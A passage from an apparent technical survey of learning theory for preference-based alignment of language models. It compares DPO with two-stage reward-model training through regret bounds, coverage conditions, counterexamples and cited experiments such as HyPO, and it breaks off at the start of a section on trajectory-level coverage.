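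In the earlier example, a poor, a fair and a good response have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. If training overestimates the good response's reward by 1, the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 3. The trained policy then gives the three responses probabilities of 0.139, 0.302 and 0.559, whereas $\pi^*_\beta$ gives them 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318. Under the true $J_\beta$, the trained policy scores 0.721 and $\pi^*_\beta$ scores 0.844, so the regret is 0.123.

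### From error to regret

Let $\hat J_\beta$ be the regularised objective with $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$. Adding and subtracting it splits the regret into three parts:

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \big[J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - \hat J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)\big] + \big[\hat J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - \hat J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J_\beta(\hat\pi) - J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The KL penalties cancel in the outer brackets, which leaves only average errors. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Therefore

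$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}[e(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*_\beta}[e(x,y)].$$

An error that is the same for every response to a prompt causes no regret. Errors cause regret when the trained policy gives overestimated responses more often than the optimal policy does. In the example, the right-hand side is $0.559 - 0.318 = 0.241$, about twice the true regret.

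The formula derived earlier for $J_\beta$ gives the exact regret:

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta).$$

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses the same identity for a policy fitted to an estimated reward. Applying the identity to $\hat J_\beta$ shows that the middle bracket equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\hat\pi)$. The proof drops this term, whose magnitude in the example, 0.118, is the whole difference between 0.123 and 0.241.

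Both policies are reweighted versions of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the identity can also be written in terms of the error alone:

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}\big[\exp(e/\beta)\big].$$

This form shows that overestimates and underestimates have different costs:

| Error in the good response's reward | Probability that $\hat\pi$ gives it | Regret |
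|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| −1 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| +1 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| +3 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

If only one response has the wrong reward and $\pi^*_\beta$ gives it with probability $p$, underestimating its reward causes regret of at most $\beta\log\frac{1}{1-p}$, while overestimating it can cause regret of up to $\beta\log\frac1p$. For the good response these limits are 0.38 and 1.15. For a response with $p = 0.001$ they are 0.001 and 6.9, so overestimating the reward of a response that the model should almost never give is far more dangerous than underestimating it. Pessimistic methods exploit this asymmetry by using a low estimate of the reward for uncertain responses.

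### How accurate is the reward on the data?

Maximum likelihood makes the predicted preference probabilities accurate on pairs like those in the data. Regret depends on rewards, however, and the sigmoid flattens as the difference in reward grows:

| Difference in reward | Annotators who choose the better response | Increase if the difference grows by 1 | Inverse of the sigmoid's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
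| 0 | 50% | 23 points | 4 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.9 points | 22 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.16 points | 405 |
| 9 | 99.988% | 0.008 points | 8,105 |

A small error in a predicted probability therefore corresponds to an error in reward that is larger by the factor in the last column. For a difference of $R$, this factor is $2 + e^R + e^{-R}$. Let $\kappa$ be its value at the largest difference that the true or implicit rewards allow. The lemma that Song and colleagues use states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

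$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(e(x,y_1) - e(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \text{ of order } \frac{\kappa^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The lemma assumes that annotators' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and that the candidate policies $\Pi$ include $\pi^*_\beta$. It also requires the implicit reward to be bounded, which DPO does not enforce.

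The factor $\kappa^2$ overstates how hard it is to estimate the reward difference for a single pair. Suppose annotators compare two responses 10,000 times and the true difference is 6. The worse response should win about 25 times, give or take 5, so the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.2. Its variance is $\kappa/n$, whereas a variance of $\kappa^2/n$ would give a standard error of 4. The variance still grows exponentially with the reward range, but with half the exponent that $\kappa^2$ would give.

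Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that this exponential dependence on the reward range is a weakness of existing algorithms, not only of their analysis. If one response in each pair comes from a weak policy, such as the reference, the other wins almost every time even when it is far from the best, so the comparisons give little information about how to improve further. Their method collects new pairs during training and periodically replaces the policy that supplies the second response with a better one. The number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially with the reward range. Chen and colleagues present this as the answer to a question that Xie and colleagues had left open. Offline DPO cannot change the source of the second response in this way, but whoever assembles the dataset can include pairs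 of responses that are similar in quality.

### From the data to the policies

The regret bound averages the error over responses from $\pi^*_\beta$ and $\hat\pi$, while maximum likelihood controls it on responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $C$ be the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over all responses and all policies. Draw $y_1$ from $\pi^*_\beta$ and $y_2$ from $\hat\pi$. Since an average is at most the square root of the average square,

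$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(x,y_2) - e(x,y_1)\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(e(x,y_2) - e(x,y_1)\big)^2\Big]} \;\le\; \sqrt{C^2\,\varepsilon} \;=\; C\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

Each of the two responses is at most $C$ times as likely as under the reference, so the square root contains a factor of $C^2$. Regret is therefore of order $C\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is the theorem of Song and colleagues. Substituting the value of $\varepsilon$ gives a regret of order $C\kappa\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$.

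A low loss guarantees nothing about a response missing from the data. In the earlier example, the three policies have identical losses but regrets of 0, 0.24 and 0.23. One question about coverage is whether DPO needs $C$ to be finite for every policy or only for the best one.

### Where the bound becomes loose

In the running example, a policy could give the good response every time, while the reference gives it one time in ten, so $C = 10$. Two responses drawn from the reference include the good one exactly once 18% of the time, and the errors then differ by 1, so $\varepsilon = 0.18$. The table follows the bound through the proof, for this error and for one a tenth as large:

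| Quantity | Error of 1 | Error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True regret, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$ | 0.123 | 0.0011 |
| Difference in average error | 0.241 | 0.0022 |
| Root of the average squared difference | 0.72 | 0.066 |
| Coverage bound, $C\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 4.2 | 0.42 |

The bound of 4.2 is useless here, because the worst possible policy, which always gives the poor response, has a regret of only 1.54. The bound is too large partly because it uses the largest ratio that any policy could have. The largest ratios for $\pi^*_\beta$ and $\hat\pi$ are 3.2 and 5.6, and with these the bound would be 1.8.

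For small errors, the square root does more damage. Dividing the error by ten divides the true regret by about 110 but the coverage bound by only ten. Near the optimum, a small change in the policy has almost no first-order effect on $J_\beta$, so regret grows with the square of the error. To make this exact, move the reward gradually from $r^*$ to $\hat r$ and follow the optimal policy along the way. For some policy $\pi'$ on this path,

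$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi'}\big(e(x,y)\big) \;\le\; \frac{C\varepsilon}{4\beta}.$$

The new bound is 0.45 for an error of 1 and 0.0045 for an error of 0.1. Because $\varepsilon$ falls as $1/n$, the new bound on regularised regret falls as $1/n$, while the bound $C\sqrt\varepsilon$ falls only as $1/\sqrt n$.

This is the source of the faster rates mentioned in the first section. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* attributes the slower rates in earlier work to proof methods borrowed from unregularised problems. It also proves a lower bound for learning from directly observed rewards. For any algorithm, there is a problem in which reaching a regret of $\varepsilon_0$ takes at least about the smaller of $\log N/(\beta\varepsilon_0)$ and $\log N/\varepsilon_0^2$ observations, where $N$ measures the size of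 the reward class.

The fast rate comes with a factor of $1/\beta$ in the bound. Raising $\beta$ lowers the bound, but partly by making the problem easier. In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, which deals with sequences of $H$ decisions, the fast bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with $H$. Preventing this exponential growth requires $\beta$ to grow in proportion to $H^2$, which pushes the best policy towards the reference.

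### Rates for two-stage training and DPO

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* compares the two methods when rewards are linear in $d_R$ known features and the logarithms of policy probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalisation. It assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a finite set of prompts and responses, a class that contains the optimal policy, and exact optimisation. Leaving out coverage factors and other constants, the statistical part of the regret is of order

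$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\text{ for two-stage training}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\text{ for DPO}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ these expressions give:

| Comparisons $n$ | Two-stage, $d_R = 100$ | DPO, $d_P = 100$ | DPO, $d_P = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The paper concludes that two-stage training does better when data are scarce or the reward has fewer dimensions than the policy, and that DPO eventually overtakes it. The finding about dimensions agrees with the two-token construction by Shi and colleagues, in which a reward model needed far fewer comparisons than DPO.

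The part about sample size is less convincing. If the reward and policy classes express the same rewards, both methods return the same policy at a given $\beta$, as the previous section explained, so neither can overtake the other. Kang makes the same point about exact optimisation and cites earlier work for a $1/n$ rate for two-stage training under the regularised objective. The two bounds depend on $n$ differently because they come from different analyses. The $1/\sqrt n$ bound has no factor of $1/\beta$, so it remains usable as $\beta$ approaches zero, while the DPO bound becomes infinite.

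The apparent advantage also disappears when the goal is true reward, because both methods incur a further loss of up to about $\beta$ times the divergence of the reward-maximising policy from the reference. Two-stage training can remove this loss by setting $\beta$ close to zero. DPO has to balance it against $d_P/(\beta n)$, which grows as $\beta$ shrinks. The best choice is $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a regret of the same order.

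The two-stage bound also contains the inverse slope of the sigmoid, $2 + e^{2F} + e^{-2F}$, where $F$ limits the size of the reward's weights. At $F = 3$ this factor is 405. The DPO bound is uninformative if $d_P$ is the number of parameters in a language model. With 8 billion parameters, 100,000 comparisons and $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO expression comes to 800,000, although rewards lie between 0 and 1. A useful guarantee for such a model would need a measure of complexity that reflects how large networks generalise.

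Kang argues that regret bounds look pessimistic because they require recovering the whole distribution $\pi^*_\beta$, when many applications only need the best response. His alternative, temperature-zero regret, is the reward lost by picking the response that the learned reward ranks highest. In the running example, the regularised regret is 0.123 but the temperature-zero regret is zero, because the overestimated response is also the best one. Kang proves that the expected temperature-zero regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The proof requires the best response to beat every alternative by a fixed margin, for every reward function in the class. This assumption is hard to accept for open-ended text, where a good answer usually has paraphrases that are just as good.

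### The curvature of the loss

The slope of the sigmoid is also the curvature of the logistic loss that DPO uses. Where the loss is nearly flat, two quite different implicit rewards can have almost the same loss. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, build their analysis on this point and cover DPO, IPO and several other methods at once. Suppose a policy's expected loss is within $\varepsilon_{\text{loss}}$ of the minimum. Their theorem bounds its distance from the policy $\pi^\star$ that minimises the loss on every pair:

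$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\hat\pi) \;\text{ is at most of order }\; \sqrt{\frac{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{loss}}}{c}} + e^{R}\,\frac{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{loss}}}{c}.$$

Here $c$ is the curvature of the loss, $R$ bounds the difference in log-ratio within a pair, and $C$ measures only how well the data cover $\pi^\star$. A squared loss has constant curvature, but the curvature of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as $R$ grows. Agarwal and colleagues note that this exponential factor is typical of the literature.

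For DPO under Bradley-Terry, $\pi^\star$ is $\pi^*_\beta$, but the KL divergence in the theorem has its arguments in the opposite order from the one in the regret identity. Suppose $\hat\pi$ gives a terrible response 1% of the time, $\pi^*_\beta$ gives it once in a billion responses, and the two otherwise agree. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\hat\pi)$ is 0.01, while $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$, which determines regret, is 0.15. For IPO, $\pi^\star$ is a different policy, so a smaller bound for IPO does not imply a smaller regret under $J_\beta$.

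Agarwal and colleagues tested the prediction on Reddit summaries with a T5 model of 770 million parameters. They tuned $\beta$ separately for each loss and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the summaries with those of the initial model. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed near its peak. At the end of training, the methods that used the reference policy had these values:

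| Loss | Average difference in log-ratio | Estimated curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 73 | 0.00066 |
| Squared (IPO) | 4.7 | 2.0 |

At DPO's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, a log-ratio difference of 73 is an implicit-reward difference of 7.3, which would mean that more than 99.9% of annotators agree. With $R = 73$, the factor $e^R$ is about $10^{31}$, which is too large for the theorem to be numerically useful for this model. The experiment supports only the direction of the prediction.

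The T5 experiment does not isolate curvature as the cause of the collapse, because the squared loss also differs from the logistic loss in having a finite target for each pair. The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks as log-ratios grow, which *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) regards as a form of regularisation that persists, but in this experiment it shrank too late to prevent the collapse. The paper also shows that losses of this kind all resemble the squared loss while log-ratios are small, which may explain why the two methods improved together at first.

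### Does training find the minimiser?

The three-step proof concerns a policy that minimises the DPO loss. Song and colleagues state that their analysis is purely statistical, so it does not establish whether gradient descent finds such a policy. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* proves that gradient descent converges for log-linear policies. The upper bound on the error is multiplied by $1 - \beta/n$ at each step. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, reducing the bound tenfold takes about 230,000 steps, compared with 23,000 for fitting a linear reward model. These are worst-case figures, and the bound covers error only in the directions in which the features of compared responses differ. The argument does not extend to neural networks, because their loss is not a convex function of the parameters.

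Moving closer to the minimum of the DPO loss does not guarantee higher expected reward either. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) observes that no theorem establishes how much a fall in the loss raises expected reward. In the T5 experiment, both fell for most of the run. The probabilities of preferred and rejected summaries both collapsed, but those of the rejected summaries fell faster, so the loss approached zero while the summaries got worse.

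Developers therefore stop training early, and the model they release is not the minimiser the proof describes. Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping as a restriction on the policy class, since a model can move only so far from its starting point in a limited number of steps. The bound then applies to the stopped model, provided that the smaller class still contains $\pi^\star$ and the model comes close to the lowest loss within that class, though neither condition is easy to check for a real network.

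## Which responses must the data cover?

The coverage coefficient $C$ in the bound $C\sqrt\varepsilon$ is a maximum over all policies. Song and colleagues argue that DPO needs the maximum to include every policy, but that two-stage training can use a maximum over a smaller set.

### Three conditions

Suppose that both responses in each pair come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coverage coefficient of a single policy is then

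$$C(\pi) = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $0/0$ counts as zero. The three conditions differ in which policies must have a bounded coefficient. The last column gives the values for the earlier example, in which the reference gives the poor, fair and good responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1:

| Condition | Policies with a bounded $C(\pi)$ | Coefficient in the example |
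|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | all policies | 10 |
| KL-ball coverage | all policies with a KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of at most $k$ | 5 for $k = 0.5$ |
| Single-policy coverage | the comparison policy alone | 3.2 for $\pi^*_\beta$ |

Global coverage implies KL-ball coverage, which implies single-policy coverage if the comparison policy lies inside the ball. Huang and colleagues use a milder version of the coefficient, which averages the ratio over the policy's own responses. In the example, that average is 1.6 for $\pi^*_\beta$.

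Global coverage is an extreme demand for text. Some response must have a reference probability of at most one divided by the number of responses, and some policy gives that response with probability one. The global coefficient is therefore at least the number of possible responses, which is about $10^{940}$ for responses of 200 tokens.

Considering only policies near the reference helps less than one might expect, because a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference can still make some responses far more likely. For example, a policy with a divergence of 1 can give a response 9.5% of the time when the reference gives it one time in a million, a ratio of 95,000. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the KL-ball coefficient is always finite but can be exponentially large, so they assume that it is reasonably small.

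### A good fit with infinite regret

Their counterexample has one prompt and three responses. The reference policy never gives the third, so neither does the data. Take the optimal policy, which gives only the first two, and reduce both of their probabilities by the same factor:

$$\hat\pi(y_i) = \pi^*_\beta(y_i)\,e^{-\delta/\beta} \;\text{ for } i = 1, 2, \qquad \hat\pi(y_3) = 1 - e^{-\delta/\beta}.$$

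If we add back the prompt's constant $\beta\log Z$, the implicit reward is too low by exactly $\delta$ on both compared responses. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the average squared error is only 0.0001, but the policy gives the third response 9.5% of the time. Since the reference never gives that response, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite, and so is its regret under $J_\beta$.

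More comparisons of the first two responses would not correct this, because reducing both probabilities by the same factor leaves the DPO loss at its minimum. KL-ball coverage holds in this example, because no policy with a finite divergence gives the third response. KL-ball coverage is therefore not enough for DPO. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

Earlier counterexamples relied on arbitrarily large reward errors or on unanimous annotators, but this one needs neither. It holds even if DPO has accurate absolute rewards, which Bradley-Terry comparisons cannot provide. Without them, a policy could give the third response 99% of the time and still have the lowest possible loss.

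The infinite regret comes entirely from the penalty. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, giving the third response 9.5% of the time lowers the expected true reward by at most 0.095.

### How a bounded reward model prevents this

Two-stage training ends with a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. A response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability however badly the reward model scores it, provided that the score is finite. Song and colleagues assume that every score lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The divergence of the trained policy is then

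$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\frac{\hat r}{\beta}\right] - \log Z \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]}{\beta} \;\le\; \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The first inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The trained policy therefore lies in a KL ball of radius $2R'/\beta$, and the earlier proof applies with the maximum taken over that ball. Regret is of order $C_k\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $C_k$ is the KL-ball coefficient for $k = 2R'/\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average squared error.

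*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* reduces the number of samples needed for a regret of $\varepsilon_0$ under the same condition, from order $C_k^2/\varepsilon_0^2$ to order $C_k/(\beta\varepsilon_0)$. With $C_k = 10$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$, and ignoring constants, the number drops from 1,000,000 to 10,000.

But a coefficient of 10 is unrealistic for text. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the ball has radius 20. Some policy in it produces the rarest 200-token response about 1% of the time, so $C_k$ is at least about $10^{938}$, hardly better than the global coefficient. Most of this looseness comes from bounding the KL divergence instead of bounding the probability ratio directly. A reward model with scores between $-R'$ and $R'$ can raise the probability of any response by a factor of at most $\exp(2R'/\beta)$, which here is about $5 \times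 10^8$. Huang and colleagues state a ratio bound of this kind for the optimal policy. This factor is still too large to be useful at $\beta = 0.1$, but at $\beta = 1$ it is only 7.4.

### Is the comparison fair?

The theorem for two-stage training assumes bounded rewards, while the counterexample for DPO does not. Song and colleagues concede that two-stage training would fail in the same way if the reward model's score for the third response grew without limit. They defend the unequal treatment by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores, but no natural class of policies has implicit rewards that are bounded on every response.

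This difference matters in practice, but it is a difference in which functions each method may learn. Huang and colleagues point out that if the policy class contains only the optimal policies for some set of bounded rewards, DPO amounts to fitting a reward from that set and returning its optimal policy. Such a class excludes the counterexample policy, and DPO's probability ratios then have the same limit as those of two-stage training. This agrees with the equivalence theorem of Swamy and colleagues, which holds regardless of which responses the data cover.

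Huang and colleagues adopt the convention that the DPO loss is infinite for any policy that gives a response the reference policy never gives, which excludes the counterexample. But training code computes the loss only on the compared responses, so it would not detect such a policy.

An ordinary language model gives every response a positive probability, because exponentiated logits are always positive. The counterexample requires a response with zero reference probability that is also absent from the dataset, but in practice an absent response can still have a positive reference probability.

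### Tiny probabilities instead of zero

If the third response has a small reference probability $p$, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ from the reference policy. As $p$ shrinks, the global coefficient grows as $1/p$, but the greatest possible regret grows only as $\beta\log(1/p)$, plus the range of the rewards. The regret is therefore finite for any positive $p$, and the coverage bound is much too pessimistic about very rare responses.

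A policy can be bad even when the average error in its implicit reward is low. In an appendix, Song and colleagues consider a response with reference probability $1/m^4$ whose implicit reward is too high by $m$. The average squared error is $1/m^2$. With $m = 100$ and $\beta = 1$, this is only 0.0001, but the trained policy gives that response almost every time. The policy's divergence from the reference is about 18. The divergence in the opposite direction, which they use to state the result, is about 82.

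An error of 100 again requires unbounded rewards. Huang and colleagues provide a case with rewards between 0 and 1, in the setting described earlier, where two rare responses each have reference probability $1/(2n)$. There is also a common response, with reference probability 1/2 and a reward of 1/2. The remaining probability belongs to a response with a reward of 0. Suppose $n = 10{,}000$, neither rare response appears, and training selects the wrong one of the two candidate rewards:

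| $\beta$ | Probability of the worthless rare response | True reward lost against always giving the common response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.34 |
| 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.50 |

Given the same two candidate rewards, two-stage training returns exactly the same policies as DPO. The separation between the two methods disappears when every reference probability is positive and both use the same bounded rewards.

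The example also shows that single-policy coverage is not enough to prevent either method from failing. The policy that always gives the common response has a coverage coefficient of only 2, yet both methods can do much worse than this policy. A larger $\beta$ prevents the failure here, but Huang and colleagues extend the construction so that no value of $\beta$ works for DPO. Song and colleagues had conjectured that single-policy coverage is insufficient for two-stage training with a KL penalty. Methods with guarantees that need only single-policy coverage use a stronger form of pessimism.

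The problem is worse when each pair has few labels. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) study a dataset in which each response appears in one pair with one label, and a policy that can set each response's probability separately. The DPO loss then approaches its lower limit as the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero, provided that each preferred response keeps some probability. The preferred responses might have a total probability of one in a million, with nearly all the rest going to responses that nobody compared. This can happen even when the reference policy gives every response positive probability. Fisch and colleagues report that a larger $\beta$ only slows the approach to such a policy.

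Other work reaches similar conclusions about the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) observes that the DPO objective has no explicit gradient that raises the probability of excellent responses missing from the comparisons. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) examines what DPO needs to reach the optimal policy with unlimited comparisons from a fixed source. It argues that a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to cover enough for the most advanced models.

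### Learning about responses that nobody compared

In most of these examples, the comparisons give no information about the missing response. But real responses have much in common, so a model may learn about some of them from others. Suppose the poor, fair and good responses have known quality scores $\phi$ of 0, 1 and 2, and we allow only policies whose implicit reward is $w\phi(y)$ plus a constant, for some number $w$. Comparisons between the poor and fair responses alone now reveal that $w = 1$, which also fixes the reward of the good response. If rewards are measured relative to the poor response, an error in $w$ makes the error for the good response twice the error for the fair one, but it cannot grow without limit.

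Feature coverage generalises this idea to a reward that is linear in a vector of features $\phi(y)$. With $\mu$ for the data distribution, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\phi(y)^\top \Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi(y)\big] \le C_\phi, \qquad \Sigma_\mu = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top\big].$$

The matrix $\Sigma_\mu$ measures how much the data vary in each direction of feature space. The average squared error of a linear reward under $\pi$ is at most $C_\phi$ times its average squared error on the data. If the data contain only the poor and fair responses, in equal numbers, the policy that always gives the good response has a feature coefficient of 8 but an infinite probability ratio to the data distribution.

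This coefficient need not depend on the number of responses. With $d$ independent features, a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees that some data distribution keeps the coefficient at or below $d$ for every policy. A requirement based on probability ratios can therefore greatly overstate how many different responses annotators must see.

Song and colleagues use feature coverage to explain how DPO can make the best response more likely even when it is missing from the data, while all the compared responses become less likely. Their proof uses three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and only the first two appear in the data. The printed reward weights, (10, 1), make the unseen response the worst, presumably by mistake. Swapping the weights gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the argument then works. If the three responses start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the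 optimal policy gives the unseen response 99% of the time.

They also ran two simulations. In the first, 100 responses had 16 features each, and DPO trained on 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses. It raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. In the second, 500 responses had unrelated rewards, and the comparisons covered half of the responses. DPO still raised the average probability of the uncovered half, although nothing in the data indicated whether those responses were good.

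Which simulation is closer to a language model depends on what the language model's responses have in common. The true reward and the implicit reward must both follow the same features, and a network's features change during training. In the paraphrase experiments by Razin and colleagues, implicit reward models extrapolated from the tokens instead of the meaning, which is a reason for caution. Huang and colleagues make a related point with an example in which a restricted set of rewards leads DPO to extrapolate confidently and wrongly.

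### Adding the missing penalty

DPO is supposed to contain a KL penalty already, so it may seem odd that the trained model can drift. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, locate the problem by expanding the loss around the start of training. With $\rho$ for the difference between the two log-ratios in a pair,

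$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2].$$

The second term rewards the model for separating preferred from rejected responses, and the third restrains it. If the pairs come from the current model, the gradient of the third term is proportional to that of the KL penalty. If they come from the reference model, the two gradients agree only while the model stays near its starting point. In an example with four responses, Nguyen and colleagues found that the gradients could point in opposing directions when $\beta$ was small.

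Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which Song and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds an explicit KL penalty to DPO. Each training step computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs. It also samples new responses from the current model and averages their log-ratios to estimate the model's KL divergence from the reference. Training minimises the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times this divergence. The new responses need no labels or reward model. In theory, a strict limit of $2R'/\beta$ on the divergence would give DPO the same KL-ball guarantee as two-stage training. HyPO uses the adjustable weight $\lambda$ instead because $R'$ is unknown.

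They tested the method on TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with two Pythia models and three random seeds:

| Model | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO minimises divergence, so the higher win rate is better evidence than the fall in divergence that the drift was harmful. A second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the last four layers trained on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench rating from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO also had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (30.7% against 28.4%), but it included an extra length penalty in this test, so the KL penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Generating the new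 responses increased training time from 3 hours to 18.

These measurements also show how far the counterexample is from ordinary training. DPO's divergence on the larger model was 69, whereas in the counterexample it is infinite. Multiplying 69 by the $\beta$ of 0.05 used in training gives 3.4, the average implicit reward of the model's own responses. DPO drifted too far, but the bound $2R'/\beta$ would permit the same divergence in two-stage training with a reward model whose scores lie between about −1.7 and 1.7.

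Nguyen and colleagues tried to restore the penalty without generating any text. They weighted each pair of responses by how much more likely the current model was to write them than the reference model was, and capped the weights. On Reddit summaries with Llama-3.2-3B and a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), most methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, whereas the weighted version of DPO kept improving or levelled off at a much lower divergence. The weighted method had no additional data, which supports the view that part of DPO's decline comes from weak regularisation. But some of the benefit might come from early stopping, because the weights shrink during training and effectively end it early.

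### Does coverage explain why online training wins?

Song and colleagues offered their separation as one explanation for why online methods perform better. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had already tested a version of this idea in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained T5 models on four preference datasets, using the IPO loss both online and offline. Online training generally gave better results at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results beat the best offline results on all four datasets. The hypothesis that online training benefits from more diverse responses did not convincingly explain the gap.

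Diversity differs from coverage in the sense of a probability ratio, though. A varied dataset from many other models can cover the trained model's own responses poorly, while a narrow dataset from the starting model can cover them well. Tang and colleagues found that offline training improved when the responses came from a distribution close to the starting model. That finding fits the ratio-based account of coverage, although their test of diversity counts against the looser account, which treats coverage as diversity.

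Swamy and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the coverage theorems, later concluded that poor regularisation explains only part of the gap. HyPO, which adds the penalty to DPO, still fell short of PPO on summaries. SimPO performs well on several benchmarks without a reference policy. Online methods also do better on tasks where staying close to the reference is of little use. In their own experiment, described earlier, online training still did better when both procedures used the same regulariser.

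None of this contradicts the theorems, which describe the worst case, but it limits how much of the observed gap the theorems can explain. Shi and colleagues find that DPO and two-stage training can also differ for other reasons. The model classes may be too small to contain the right answer, and learning a policy may take more comparisons than learning a reward model. The coverage theorems also treat the data distribution as fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) drops that assumption and analyses how coverage changes as the model being trained supplies its own responses.

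## When does coverage have to hold for whole trajectories?

The coverage coefficients so far compare the probabilities of complete responses. Reinforcement learning theory often requires only that the data contain each useful action in each useful state, not every useful combination of these state-action pairs. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares the two requirements.

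### Two coefficients

A trajectory $\tau$ is a complete sequence of states and actions over $H$ steps. Let $d^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ produces $\tau$, and let $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the probability that it is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. If the data come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the coefficients are

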